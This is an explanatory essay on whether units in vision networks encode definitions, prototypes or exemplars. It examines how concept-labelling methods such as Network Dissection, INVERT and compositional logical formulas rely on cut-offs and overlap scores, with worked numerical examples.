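# Definitions, prototypes or examples: what features in vision networks encode, and what concept-labelling methods assume

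## Three accounts of concepts, and how they would differ in a network

A vision network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and, through many stages of arithmetic, produces an output such as the name of the object in the picture. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines what these stages do by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the outputs are right on a large collection of example images. The makers therefore have a working network without an explanation of how it works, which interpretability research tries to provide. Researchers in this field often attach a human word, called a concept label, to part of a network, such as "wheel" to a part that responds to wheels.

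Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what it means to have a concept, such as the concept of a wheel. Some say it means having a definition. Others say it means having a prototype, which is a summary of what wheels are mostly like, or a store of remembered individual wheels. The accounts differ on how anything that has the concept should respond to a good example of a wheel, a poor example, and something that is almost a wheel. Researchers can compare the accounts in a network by showing it all three and measuring its responses.

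### Layers, activation space and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. The smallest working part is the unit, which is either a neuron or a convolutional channel. A neuron produces a single number for an image, while a channel applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image and produces a map of responses. A unit's output is called its activation. Because a convolutional network applies its detectors everywhere and pools their responses, it can recognise a face anywhere in the picture, as Otsuka (2024) explains in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*.

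If a layer has 500 units, each image yields 500 numbers, one from each unit. These are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Images that produce similar numbers lie close together in it. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, where the part may be a single unit or a direction or region in activation space. (Psychologists use "feature" for the components of a concept, such as "flies" in "bird". "Property" is the safer word for those.) Training determines the axes of the space, and Otsuka remarks that they usually lack any specific meaning, which is why researchers have to look for labels.

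### Definitions, and why psychologists turned away from them

The oldest of the three accounts holds that most concepts encode necessary and sufficient conditions for applying them. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, give the stock example: a bachelor is an adult, is male and is not married. A better example comes from Hampton (2024), who recalls in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* serving on a London jury in a trial for receiving stolen goods. To convict, the jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that somebody had stolen it beforehand, and that the accused knew this. If one condition failed, certainty about the other two could not make up for it.

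On any account, a concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the set of properties by which it picks those things out. A definition links the two closely. Otsuka describes a branch of mathematics, formal concept analysis, that builds in this link by treating a concept as a pair of sets, one of objects and one of properties. The properties are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the properties. Outside such systems, one extension can have several intensions. For example, "gold" and "element with atomic number 79", a pair Laurence and Margolis use, refer to the same substance under different descriptions.

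This matters for labelling because a researcher who records which images activate a unit has a sample of the feature's extension, and many intensions fit any finite sample. If every wheel in the test images happens to be dark, round and near the ground, then "wheel" and "dark disc near the ground" fit the evidence equally well.

Laurence and Margolis take a further difficulty from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which is that the conditions in someone's head may not fix a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to. People once believed that smallpox came from evil spirits or bad blood. Saying they were wrong about smallpox presupposes that their concept applied to smallpox, and not to whatever would have fitted their beliefs. Similarly, suppose that a unit labelled "wheel" responds to a dinner plate. One could say that the unit has made an error about wheels, or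 that it correctly detects round things and the label is wrong. The activations alone are not enough to determine which description is right.

However, psychologists changed their minds mostly because nobody could find the definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that no property is common to everything we call a game, and football, Go and Tetris seem to support this. Games are linked by what he called family resemblance. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates the idea with items made of the elements AB, BC, CD and DE, where each item shares an element with another but no element is common to all of them. Hampton doubts that Wittgenstein meant this as a general theory, but psychologists took it up as one.

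Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 items per category and a minute and a half for each item. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of these shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were of little use for telling members from non-members. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the rest of its category shared its attributes, and compared the scores with typicality, measured by other people's ratings of how good an example of the category the item was. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people keep insisting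 a definition must exist because the word makes them think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

They repeated the exercise with 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Typicality again rose with the number of shared attributes, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. But unlike furniture or fruit, these categories had many attributes that all their members shared. The argument that a category can't be defined because its members lack common attributes is therefore weaker for "car" than for "vehicle", and the labels researchers give to vision networks are often concrete ones like "car".

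Typicality also affects performance. Laurence and Margolis report ratings of how well items exemplify fruit, in which an apple scores 1.3 and an olive 6.2 on a scale where 1 marks the best examples. They also report experiments in which people confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and make fewer mistakes with typical cases. If belonging to a category only requires meeting its conditions, all members meet them equally, and it is hard to see what would cause these differences.

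### Comparing with an average, or with remembered cases

The prototype account explains them by similarity. Laurence and Margolis illustrate it with six properties of a typical bird: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. An animal's score is the number of these properties it has minus the number it lacks. A robin scores 6. An animal with four of the six scores 2, which may well be enough to count as a bird. A chicken, credited only with laying eggs, scores −4, so counting it as a bird would require a low cut-off or more weight on some properties than others. None of the six is necessary, and an animal that lacks one can make up for it with another.

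On the exemplar account, people compare a new thing with individual members of a category they remember, rather than with a summary of the category. Lieto (2019), in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, uses the penguin to show where this helps. A penguin is unlike the typical bird, but someone who remembers one penguin, and that it was a bird, can easily recognise the next one as a bird.

*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* brings the two accounts under one framework. Each needs a description of the category, a measure of similarity, and a rule that turns similarities into the probability of a choice. The accounts differ only in the description, which is the average of the members in one case and the whole set of members in the other. In the versions that Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) use in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation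 and memory*, the distance d between two items is the weighted sum of their differences on each dimension, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Leaving out the weights, and writing x for the new item and x_i for the stored members of category A:

- Prototype similarity: S_A(x) = exp(−d(x, mean of A))
- Exemplar similarity: S_A(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, x_i)), summed over the members of A
- Choice probability, for either account: P(A given x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x))

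Similarity in the exemplar formula falls exponentially with distance, so two items one step apart are more than twice as similar as two items two steps apart. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* points out that the closest stored cases therefore dominate the sum. The full models also multiply every distance by a sensitivity parameter c, which sets how steeply similarity falls. Some versions, including the one in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, raise the similarities to a further power to make choices more or less decisive.

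An example on a line shows how the formulas can give different results. Category A has members at 0 and 4, so its mean is 2. Category B has members at 2.6 and 3.0, so its mean is 2.8. The new item is at 3.9.

| Rule | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | exp(−1.9) ≈ 0.150 | exp(−1.1) ≈ 0.333 | 0.31 |
| Exemplar | exp(−3.9) + exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.925 | exp(−1.3) + exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.679 | 0.58 |

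The prototype rule puts the item in B, because 3.9 is nearer to B's mean of 2.8 than to A's mean of 2. The exemplar rule puts it in A, because a stored member of A lies right beside it, at 4. The prototype rule puts even that member in B, again with a probability of 0.31 for A, because it favours B at every point above 2.4, the midpoint between the means. The exemplar rule favours B only between about 1.1 and 3.7, and A everywhere else.

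The result depends on the sensitivity, c. With c = 3 the exemplar rule gives A a probability of 0.89, but with c below about 0.6 similarity falls off so gradually that the distant member at 0 lowers A's probability, and the exemplar rule also chooses B. An exemplar model with low sensitivity can therefore look very much like a prototype model.

Experimenters deliberately build the same conflict into their materials. Hutchinson and colleagues analyse a task in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories, whose central words were "gafuzi" and "livamo". Most words differed from their own central word by one letter, but each category had one exception that was a single letter away from the other category's central word. For example, "livazo" belongs with "gafuzi" but differs from "livamo" by one letter. A prototype rule that gets the ordinary words right must get "livazo" wrong.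 Without such exceptions, Hutchinson and colleagues argue, the data hardly discriminate between the two models. How well each formula fits human judgements of photographs is a separate empirical question.

Besides these three accounts, there are theory-based accounts, which hold that a concept gets its identity from its place in a set of explanatory beliefs, as "cat" does from its place in what a person thinks about animals. Mixed accounts, such as Lieto's, hold that a single concept can draw on definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories on different occasions.

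### What each account predicts of a feature

Suppose a unit in a network is labelled "wheel". If the feature has definitional structure, the unit should respond equally to every wheel, whether it belongs to a racing bicycle or a wheelbarrow, and to nothing else. It should not respond to an object that lacks even one necessary property of a wheel, however wheel-like the rest of the image is.

If the feature has prototype structure, its response should peak at a central case and decline with distance from it. The central case need not have been in the network's training data. Hampton describes a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele in which people who had learned to classify distorted patterns of nine dots could then easily classify the undistorted originals, which they had not seen in training. Properties should also trade off, so a wheel with no spokes but a very clear rim and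 hub might produce as strong a response as one with spokes and a faint rim.

If the feature has exemplar structure, its response should depend on how similar the input is to the nearest stored case. The response may then have several peaks, some of them in odd places, such as near an unusual training image that resembles little else in its category. An ordinary vision network keeps no list of its training images, so this is a prediction about the pattern of responses, which the trained weights could produce without anything we would call a memory of a particular picture. A strong response to an average image is not enough to establish a prototype, because an exemplar rule also gives the average a high score if many stored cases surround it. The test has to use inputs that the rules score differently, like the item at 3.9.

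### Why graded response does not refute a definition

It is tempting to take any grading of responses as evidence against a definition. The argument would go like this:

1. If a concept has a definition, all its members belong equally, and nobody will rate one a better example than another.
2. People do rate some members as better examples than others.
3. Therefore the concept has no definition.

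Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested the argument on concepts that plainly have definitions. They used odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure, alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. Their subjects rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. In a second experiment, people verified the better examples faster, both in the well-defined categories and in the rest. In a third, Armstrong and colleagues asked new subjects whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The subjects judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but still gave graded ratings. Laurence and Margolis report one comparison from this work, in which subjects rated 8 a better even number than 34.

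So premise 1 is false, or at least its second half does not follow from its first. Laurence and Margolis suggest that this is because some properties make a thing a member of its category, while others are only good signs that it is one. Typicality ratings and quick judgements may reflect the signs. Several theorists have therefore proposed that a concept has two parts, a core that settles membership and a faster procedure for recognising members. Hampton, a longtime defender of prototypes, accepts the point, noting that some instances of a given crime, and some British citizens, are more typical than others. Hampton also reports that people rate a whale higher for typicality as a fish than for membership, and a sea horse the reverse.

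This doesn't help with fruit or furniture, which nobody could define, but it does mean that a unit's graded or uniform responses can't settle whether a network uses a definition. A unit that responds strongly to some wheels and weakly to others may be adding up signs of a wheel, with a later layer applying a strict condition to the total. A unit that computes similarity to an average may level off at a maximum, and so respond almost equally to all clear members without using a definition. Removing properties one at a time, to see whether others can compensate, is more informative than checking whether responses are graded.

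### What a labelling method may presuppose

The accounts also differ in the mathematics that suits them. Otsuka pairs the definitional tradition with lattices, which order concepts by generality so that any two have a nearest common generalisation and a nearest common specialisation. Prototype and exemplar theories go with metric spaces, in which there is a distance between any two points. Some accounts hold that a concept's properties constrain one another, as lungs go with flight and gills do not. These accounts go with manifolds, because the possible instances lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Another idea is that grasping an object means knowing how it can change and remain the same thing. This goes with groups of transformations, such as the shifts that move a face across an image without changing which face it is.

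Otsuka offers this as a comparison of models and takes no position on whether brains resemble networks. Lattice and geometric structures can also coexist. Some language models represent each word as a box in a space, where one box lying inside another means "is a kind of", and the boxes form a lattice. Any network's activations are points in a space by construction, so the existence of that space is no evidence that the network's features are prototypes.

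A method for labelling features may rely on any of four assumptions, which are worth distinguishing because a method can need one without the others.

The first is sharp membership, meaning that every input either has the feature or lacks it. A method assumes this whenever it applies a cut-off to activations and counts what lies above it. Sharp membership and having a definition don't imply each other. A cut-off on similarity to an average gives sharp membership without a definition. Conversely, Laurence and Margolis point out that "black cat" can be defined as a cat that is black, yet has borderline cases wherever black shades into grey.

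Assuming that a concept has a definition is stronger than assuming that it has a cut-off. It requires separate conditions, each of which an item must meet on its own, like the three elements that Hampton's jury had to find. A cut-off such as "similarity to the average above 0.5" is technically a necessary and sufficient condition, but if that counted as a definition, every concept with a cut-off would have one and the assumption would add nothing.

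A method may also assume that inputs with the feature fill a region of a certain shape in activation space. It may require that a single flat boundary separate them from all other inputs, or that the region be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The theory of conceptual spaces holds that natural concepts correspond to convex regions. In the example on the line, the prototype rule gives each category one unbroken stretch, while the exemplar rule gives category A two stretches with B between them. Under the exemplar rule, a method that looks for one convex region would miss part of A.

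The last assumption is that a human word fits the feature. People have categories for which they have no word, and Hampton mentions a quality in the taste of certain wines and particular ways of walking. In most psychological work, the experimenter chooses the properties first and builds the concept out of them. Otsuka observes that this order is reversed in a network, where training produces the representation and the interpreter then has to find out what its parts mean, if there are words for them. A feature could have a sharp boundary and a convex region and still match no existing word.

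## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled image regions

A large trained network has thousands of units, so inspecting and labelling them one by one is slow. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the work. The method of the same name tests every unit as a detector of each concept on a long list, then labels the unit with the concept it detects best.

### From marked images to a label

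The method needs images in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), which has 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is very uneven, with each colour appearing in an average of 59,250 images and each scene in 38.

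For each unit, the procedure is then:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation map, the grid of its responses at different positions.
2. Find the unit's cut-off T, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels where the activation reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask.
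4. For each concept, compare the mask with the marked region by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number of pixels in at least one. The counts run over all images that have some label of the same kind as the concept.
5. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, the concept becomes the unit's label.

Suppose the images have a million pixels in total. The unit's mask covers 5,000 of them, wheels cover 8,000, and 2,000 are in both. The union has 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/11,000, or about 0.18, which is well above the threshold of 0.04. With only 500 shared pixels, the IoU would be 500/12,500, which is exactly 0.04. So a unit can get the label "wheel" when little more than a tenth of its mask lies on wheels. This is a low threshold, but it is still far above chance, since a mask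 of the same size scattered at random would share about 40 pixels with the wheels and score about 0.003.

### What the cut-off assumes and what it discards

The method assumes sharp membership both for the concept and for the unit's response. It does not need the concept to have a definition, because IoU compares two sets of pixels regardless of how the unit produced its set. Three units with the same mask would get the same score even if one checked necessary conditions, another measured similarity to an average wheel and the third responded to anything close to a familiar wheel. However, the cut-off T restricts the boundary's shape, because keeping everything above T on one unit sets a single flat boundary in activation space, perpendicular to that unit's axis.

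The cut-off discards differences in activation that could distinguish the three accounts. For example, one unit might have an activation of 9 for bicycle wheels and car wheels and 0 for everything else. Another might have an activation of 9 for bicycle wheels, 7 for car wheels, 5 for wheelbarrow wheels, 4 for dinner plates and 0 for sky. With a cut-off of 6, both units get the same masks and the same label, although the second looks much more like a measure of similarity to a typical wheel. If a unit's response is graded, its top 0.5% of activations come from the cases that activate it most strongly, while poor examples and near misses fall below the cut-off.

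Of a unit's weak activations, only the very lowest seem to be noise. To test whether weak activations are noise, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into several ranges and labelled every range. A follow-up, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), found nothing in the quality of the labels to justify ignoring the lower ranges. But the labels for the very lowest activations were mostly colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue", and were the same for most units.

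### What the method found

Bau and colleagues had human raters check Network Dissection's labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to classify scenes. The raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages exclude units that people could not interpret, which were 62 of the 256 in the last layer. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks the results down by kind of concept. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of object labels but only 39% of texture labels.

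This check has the same limitation as the method, since the raters saw only the strongest responses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats. "Animal" describes its top images as well as "pet" does, and those images don't show that the unit is inactive for bears.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, any direction might match one of them. They applied a random rotation to the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to align concepts with single units, at least by this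 measure.

The training task also affected which concepts appeared. Networks trained to classify scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires.

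### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that such results show concepts in individual units. On this account, part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Co-activation:** the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

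Both conditions are neutral between definitions, prototypes and exemplars. Freiesleben thinks the evidence for co-activation is weak. Even the best units shown have an IoU of about 30%, the 0.04 threshold has no stated justification, and up to 37 units in ResNet, a deeper network, share the label "airplane".

The first figure is right, as the project page of Bau and colleagues lists a ResNet unit for trains with a score of 0.293 and two airplane units with scores of 0.172 and 0.156. The 37 appears to come from a plot in the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues that shows the number of detectors for each object class. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it does not justify calling a particular unit with a score of 0.05 a detector.

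A low IoU does not necessarily mean that a unit detects its concept poorly. The mask always covers about 0.5% of positions, however common the concept is. If wheels covered 20,000 of the million pixels in the example above, a unit that responded to all wheels and nothing else would have a mask of about 5,000 pixels and could not score above 0.25. Blurred outlines also lower IoU. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane unit in VGG-16, a scene classifier whose last convolutional layer has maps of only 14 by 14 positions. The unit's IoU was 9.0%, but its peak activation separated photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, in a collection the network had not trained on. That is good detection for a unit whose network never received the label "airplane".

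The 37 airplane units are not clearly a problem either. Zhou and colleagues note that units in one network that detect the same object respond to different appearances of it. If each airplane unit responded to a different view or type of airplane, the category would be spread over several clusters. That would fit stored examples or several prototypes better than a single average, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

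### What happens when researchers remove units

Freiesleben cites experiments on units' functional role in which removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's ability to detect airplanes.

The experiments come from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed one unit at a time. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. In the most extreme case, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by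 over 10 points. The 8% average does not appear in the text of the paper. The inference about the 37 units also fits poorly with the results of removing groups of units. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference.

The 2020 paper, which Freiesleben does not cite, went further with VGG-16. For each class, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much damage their individual removal did, then removed whole groups. These are their results for "ski resort":

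| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Twenty units thus account for nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. Results were similar for other classes, with average accuracy falling to 53.0% when each class's own top 20 units were removed.

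This answers the charge that units make little difference, but it only partly meets the second condition. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. The four most important units for ski resorts turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. That makes sense, but it doesn't show that every unit labelled "snow" functions as the concept snow. The same paper includes a better test, which chooses units by label, on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units whose masks best matched trees reduced the tree pixels in its pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. In this test the labels do predict what the units contribute, but for groups of 20 rather than single units, and nearly half of the tree pixels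 remained. Freiesleben's more specific claim, that single units do not represent human concepts, is therefore largely unrefuted.

### When the right word is not on the list

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises an objection that better overlap would not answer. Network Dissection picks the best label from a fixed list, and that label may still be wrong if the right one is missing. Philosophers call this the argument from a "bad lot", which Bas van Fraassen made about scientific hypotheses. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit will score poorly if Broden lacks its concept. Räz's point is more worrying, because such a unit might score fairly well for the wrong concept. A longer list would not entirely remove the problem, since several descriptions can still fit the same examples. For example, Räz observes that a network may respond to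 a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) report a wrong label of this kind in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Using the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they first labelled one unit "African chameleon". Other researchers had found that networks trained on ImageNet can rely on Chinese watermarks, which are common in some of its categories, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with a score of 0.99 out of 1, but this correction was possible only because somebody already suspected watermarks.

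### INVERT: ranking images instead of cutting off activations

Bykov and colleagues obtained these labels with their own method, INVERT, which does away with the unit's cut-off. It requires labels for whole images but no outlined regions, and it usually averages a unit's activation map into one number per image. A concept's score is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image without it. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC:

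AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation) / (all pairs of one image with the concept and one without)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three images with wheels produce activations of 9, 7 and 4, and three without produce 5, 1 and 0. Pairing each wheel image with each image without wheels gives nine pairs. The wheel image has the higher activation in every pair except 4 and 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

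INVERT still treats the concept as all-or-nothing, but it treats the response as graded. It uses only part of that grading, because the AUC would stay the same if the three wheel images exchanged their activations. A unit that responds most to typical wheels can therefore score as high as one that responds most to odd ones.

Bykov and colleagues compared the methods on output units, whose correct labels are known. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right label for 73% to 87% of units, and Network Dissection for about 19%. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because a classifier's output units produce no map and the image regions came from rectangular boxes around the objects. On two networks that locate objects in images, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

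The two scores can select completely different labels for a unit inside a network. For one unit in the third block of a ResNet, IoU selected "car" and AUC selected "ocean". The IoU for "ocean" was zero, although ocean scenes were among the images that activated the unit most. Across that block, the labels with the best IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, which is close to chance. However, AUC favours narrow categories, so Bykov and colleagues let the user set a minimum share of images that a concept must cover. The label can change with this setting.

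### Scores and thresholds since 2025

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, including IoU and INVERT's AUC, using two simple tests. A correct label's score should drop when the label is removed from a random half of the images that have it, and also when it is added to enough random images to double the number labelled. IoU dropped for 94% of units in the first test and for nearly all in the second. AUC passed the second test easily but dropped for only 53% of units in the first, because the images that keep the label still outrank almost all the others, and if the concept is rare, the images that lost it are only a small fraction of those without the label. AUC is therefore bad at telling a correct label from one that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets.

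Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score separates right from wrong labels for units with known concepts. Correlation between activation and concept did best, scoring 0.88 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.76 for INVERT's score. They think a cut-off throws away useful information and no single cut-off suits all units.

Cut-offs are still common. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), which uses logical formulas as labels, keeps the top 0.5% of activations, though it also confirms its findings on a broader range. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) selects strongly activating images partly by the ratio of their activation to the unit's median. Varying the required ratio between 4 and 12 made little difference, and one measure of label quality stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. Exactly where a high cut-off is set may therefore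 not matter much. But all of these settings keep the most informative images, so the similar results are not evidence about moderate responses.

Moderate activations may well carry information too. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that intervening only on the range of a neuron's activations associated with a concept altered that concept with less damage to other concepts than silencing the whole neuron. If vision units work the same way, a unit needs labels for other ranges as well as for its highest activations.

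*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) includes a measure that needs no cut-off for either the unit's response or the concept. It correlates the unit's activation on real images with a graded estimate of how far the label applies, from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. However, SigLIP's estimate could be high because a wheel is typical or merely because it is large and in plain view, so a strong correlation would not show that the unit measures typicality.

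## Logical formulas as labels for units

A logical formula states conditions, whereas a one-word label such as "wheel" doesn't specify how a unit separates wheels from other things. If the best description of a unit is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the unit seems to have something like a definition, with parts that researchers can check one by one. Of all the labels attached to units, formulas come closest to the definitional account, although a formula can fit a unit's responses without describing how the unit produces them.

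### Building a formula by search

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's cut-off and its overlap score, IoU, but replaced single concepts with formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. Each formula selects a region in each image. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels.

They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a scene classifier, with a list of 1,105 concepts. Even if a formula may only grow by one concept at a time, there are about 12 billion formulas with three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

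1. Score every single concept against the unit's mask and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT in turn. This gives roughly 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score these, keep the ten best, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and hardly improved after that. Some increase is expected, because a higher maximum length still allows all the shorter formulas. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. In their comparison, going from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of strongly activating images in which the label overlapped the mask at all stayed at 14%.

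Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. Beam search missed it for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in overlap was small, but the meaning could change. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Only the first formula requires sinks to be white, so if the formulas were definitions, a difference of 0.004 would decide whether that requirement held.

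### Sports fields, rails and water that is not blue

Network Dissection labels unit 106 of ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins eight labels with OR: tennis court, badminton court, volleyball court, baseball field, baseball stadium, batter's box, pitch and bullring. It then excludes football fields and railings with AND NOT.

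A pixel satisfies this formula if it has at least one of the eight labels and neither of the two excluded ones. A tennis court qualifies, but a railing at its edge does not. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

The formula is clearly a better description than "bullring", but it would be a poor definition. If the mask and the formula's region were the same size, an IoU of 0.17 would mean that each shares only 29% of its pixels with the other. Blurred outlines and the fixed size of the mask explain some of the mismatch, as they do with single concepts. But we would also expect this list of eight kinds of field from a unit that measures similarity to an average sports field, if football fields happened to fall just below the cut-off.

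Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 units and judged 31% of the units polysemantic, meaning they respond to at least some unrelated things. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose words were related, as with unit 106, and 10 had formulas that narrow a concept with AND NOT. The remaining 28 responded to something visually coherent, although the words in their formulas had little to do with each other. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Here the formula gives part of the feature's extension, but a person has to look at the images to find the intension.

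Mu and Andreas went beyond fitting formulas and tested one by editing a picture. A unit that contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as expected from the formula. However, several other networks changed their answers in the same way, and Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the training data. The result is better evidence that the colour of the water affects these networks' answers than that this unit applies "not blue" as a condition.

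### Why a fitting formula does not show a definition

Suppose that images of wheels differ in only three properties: spokes, a rim and a hub. Consider three imaginary units.

The first has a prototype with all three properties and responds with exp(−d), where d is the number of properties the image lacks. The second stores three exemplars, each with a different pair of the properties. It sums exp(−d) over the exemplars, where d is now the number of properties on which the image and the exemplar differ. The third responds with 1 if at least two of the three properties are present, and 0 otherwise.

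| Properties in the image | Prototype unit | Exemplar unit | Rule unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Any two | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Any one | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.3 for the prototype unit and 1 for the exemplar unit, all three units select the same images. The same formula then fits each of them perfectly:

(spokes AND rim) OR (spokes AND hub) OR (rim AND hub)

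Only the third unit works by applying this rule. No single property in the rule is necessary, since an image can lack any one of them and still qualify. Satisfying the whole formula is necessary and sufficient for qualifying only in the trivial sense that meeting any cut-off is.

The same method works for any finite set of images. Each image that activates the unit gets a conjunction of all the labels it has and the negations of all those it lacks. Joining these conjunctions with OR gives a formula that is true of every image that activates the unit and of no other, provided that no inactive image has exactly the same labels as an active one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* likewise notes that the best possible overlap would converge to 1 if formulas could be of any length. A perfect fit therefore can't distinguish a definition from a prototype or from stored exemplars.

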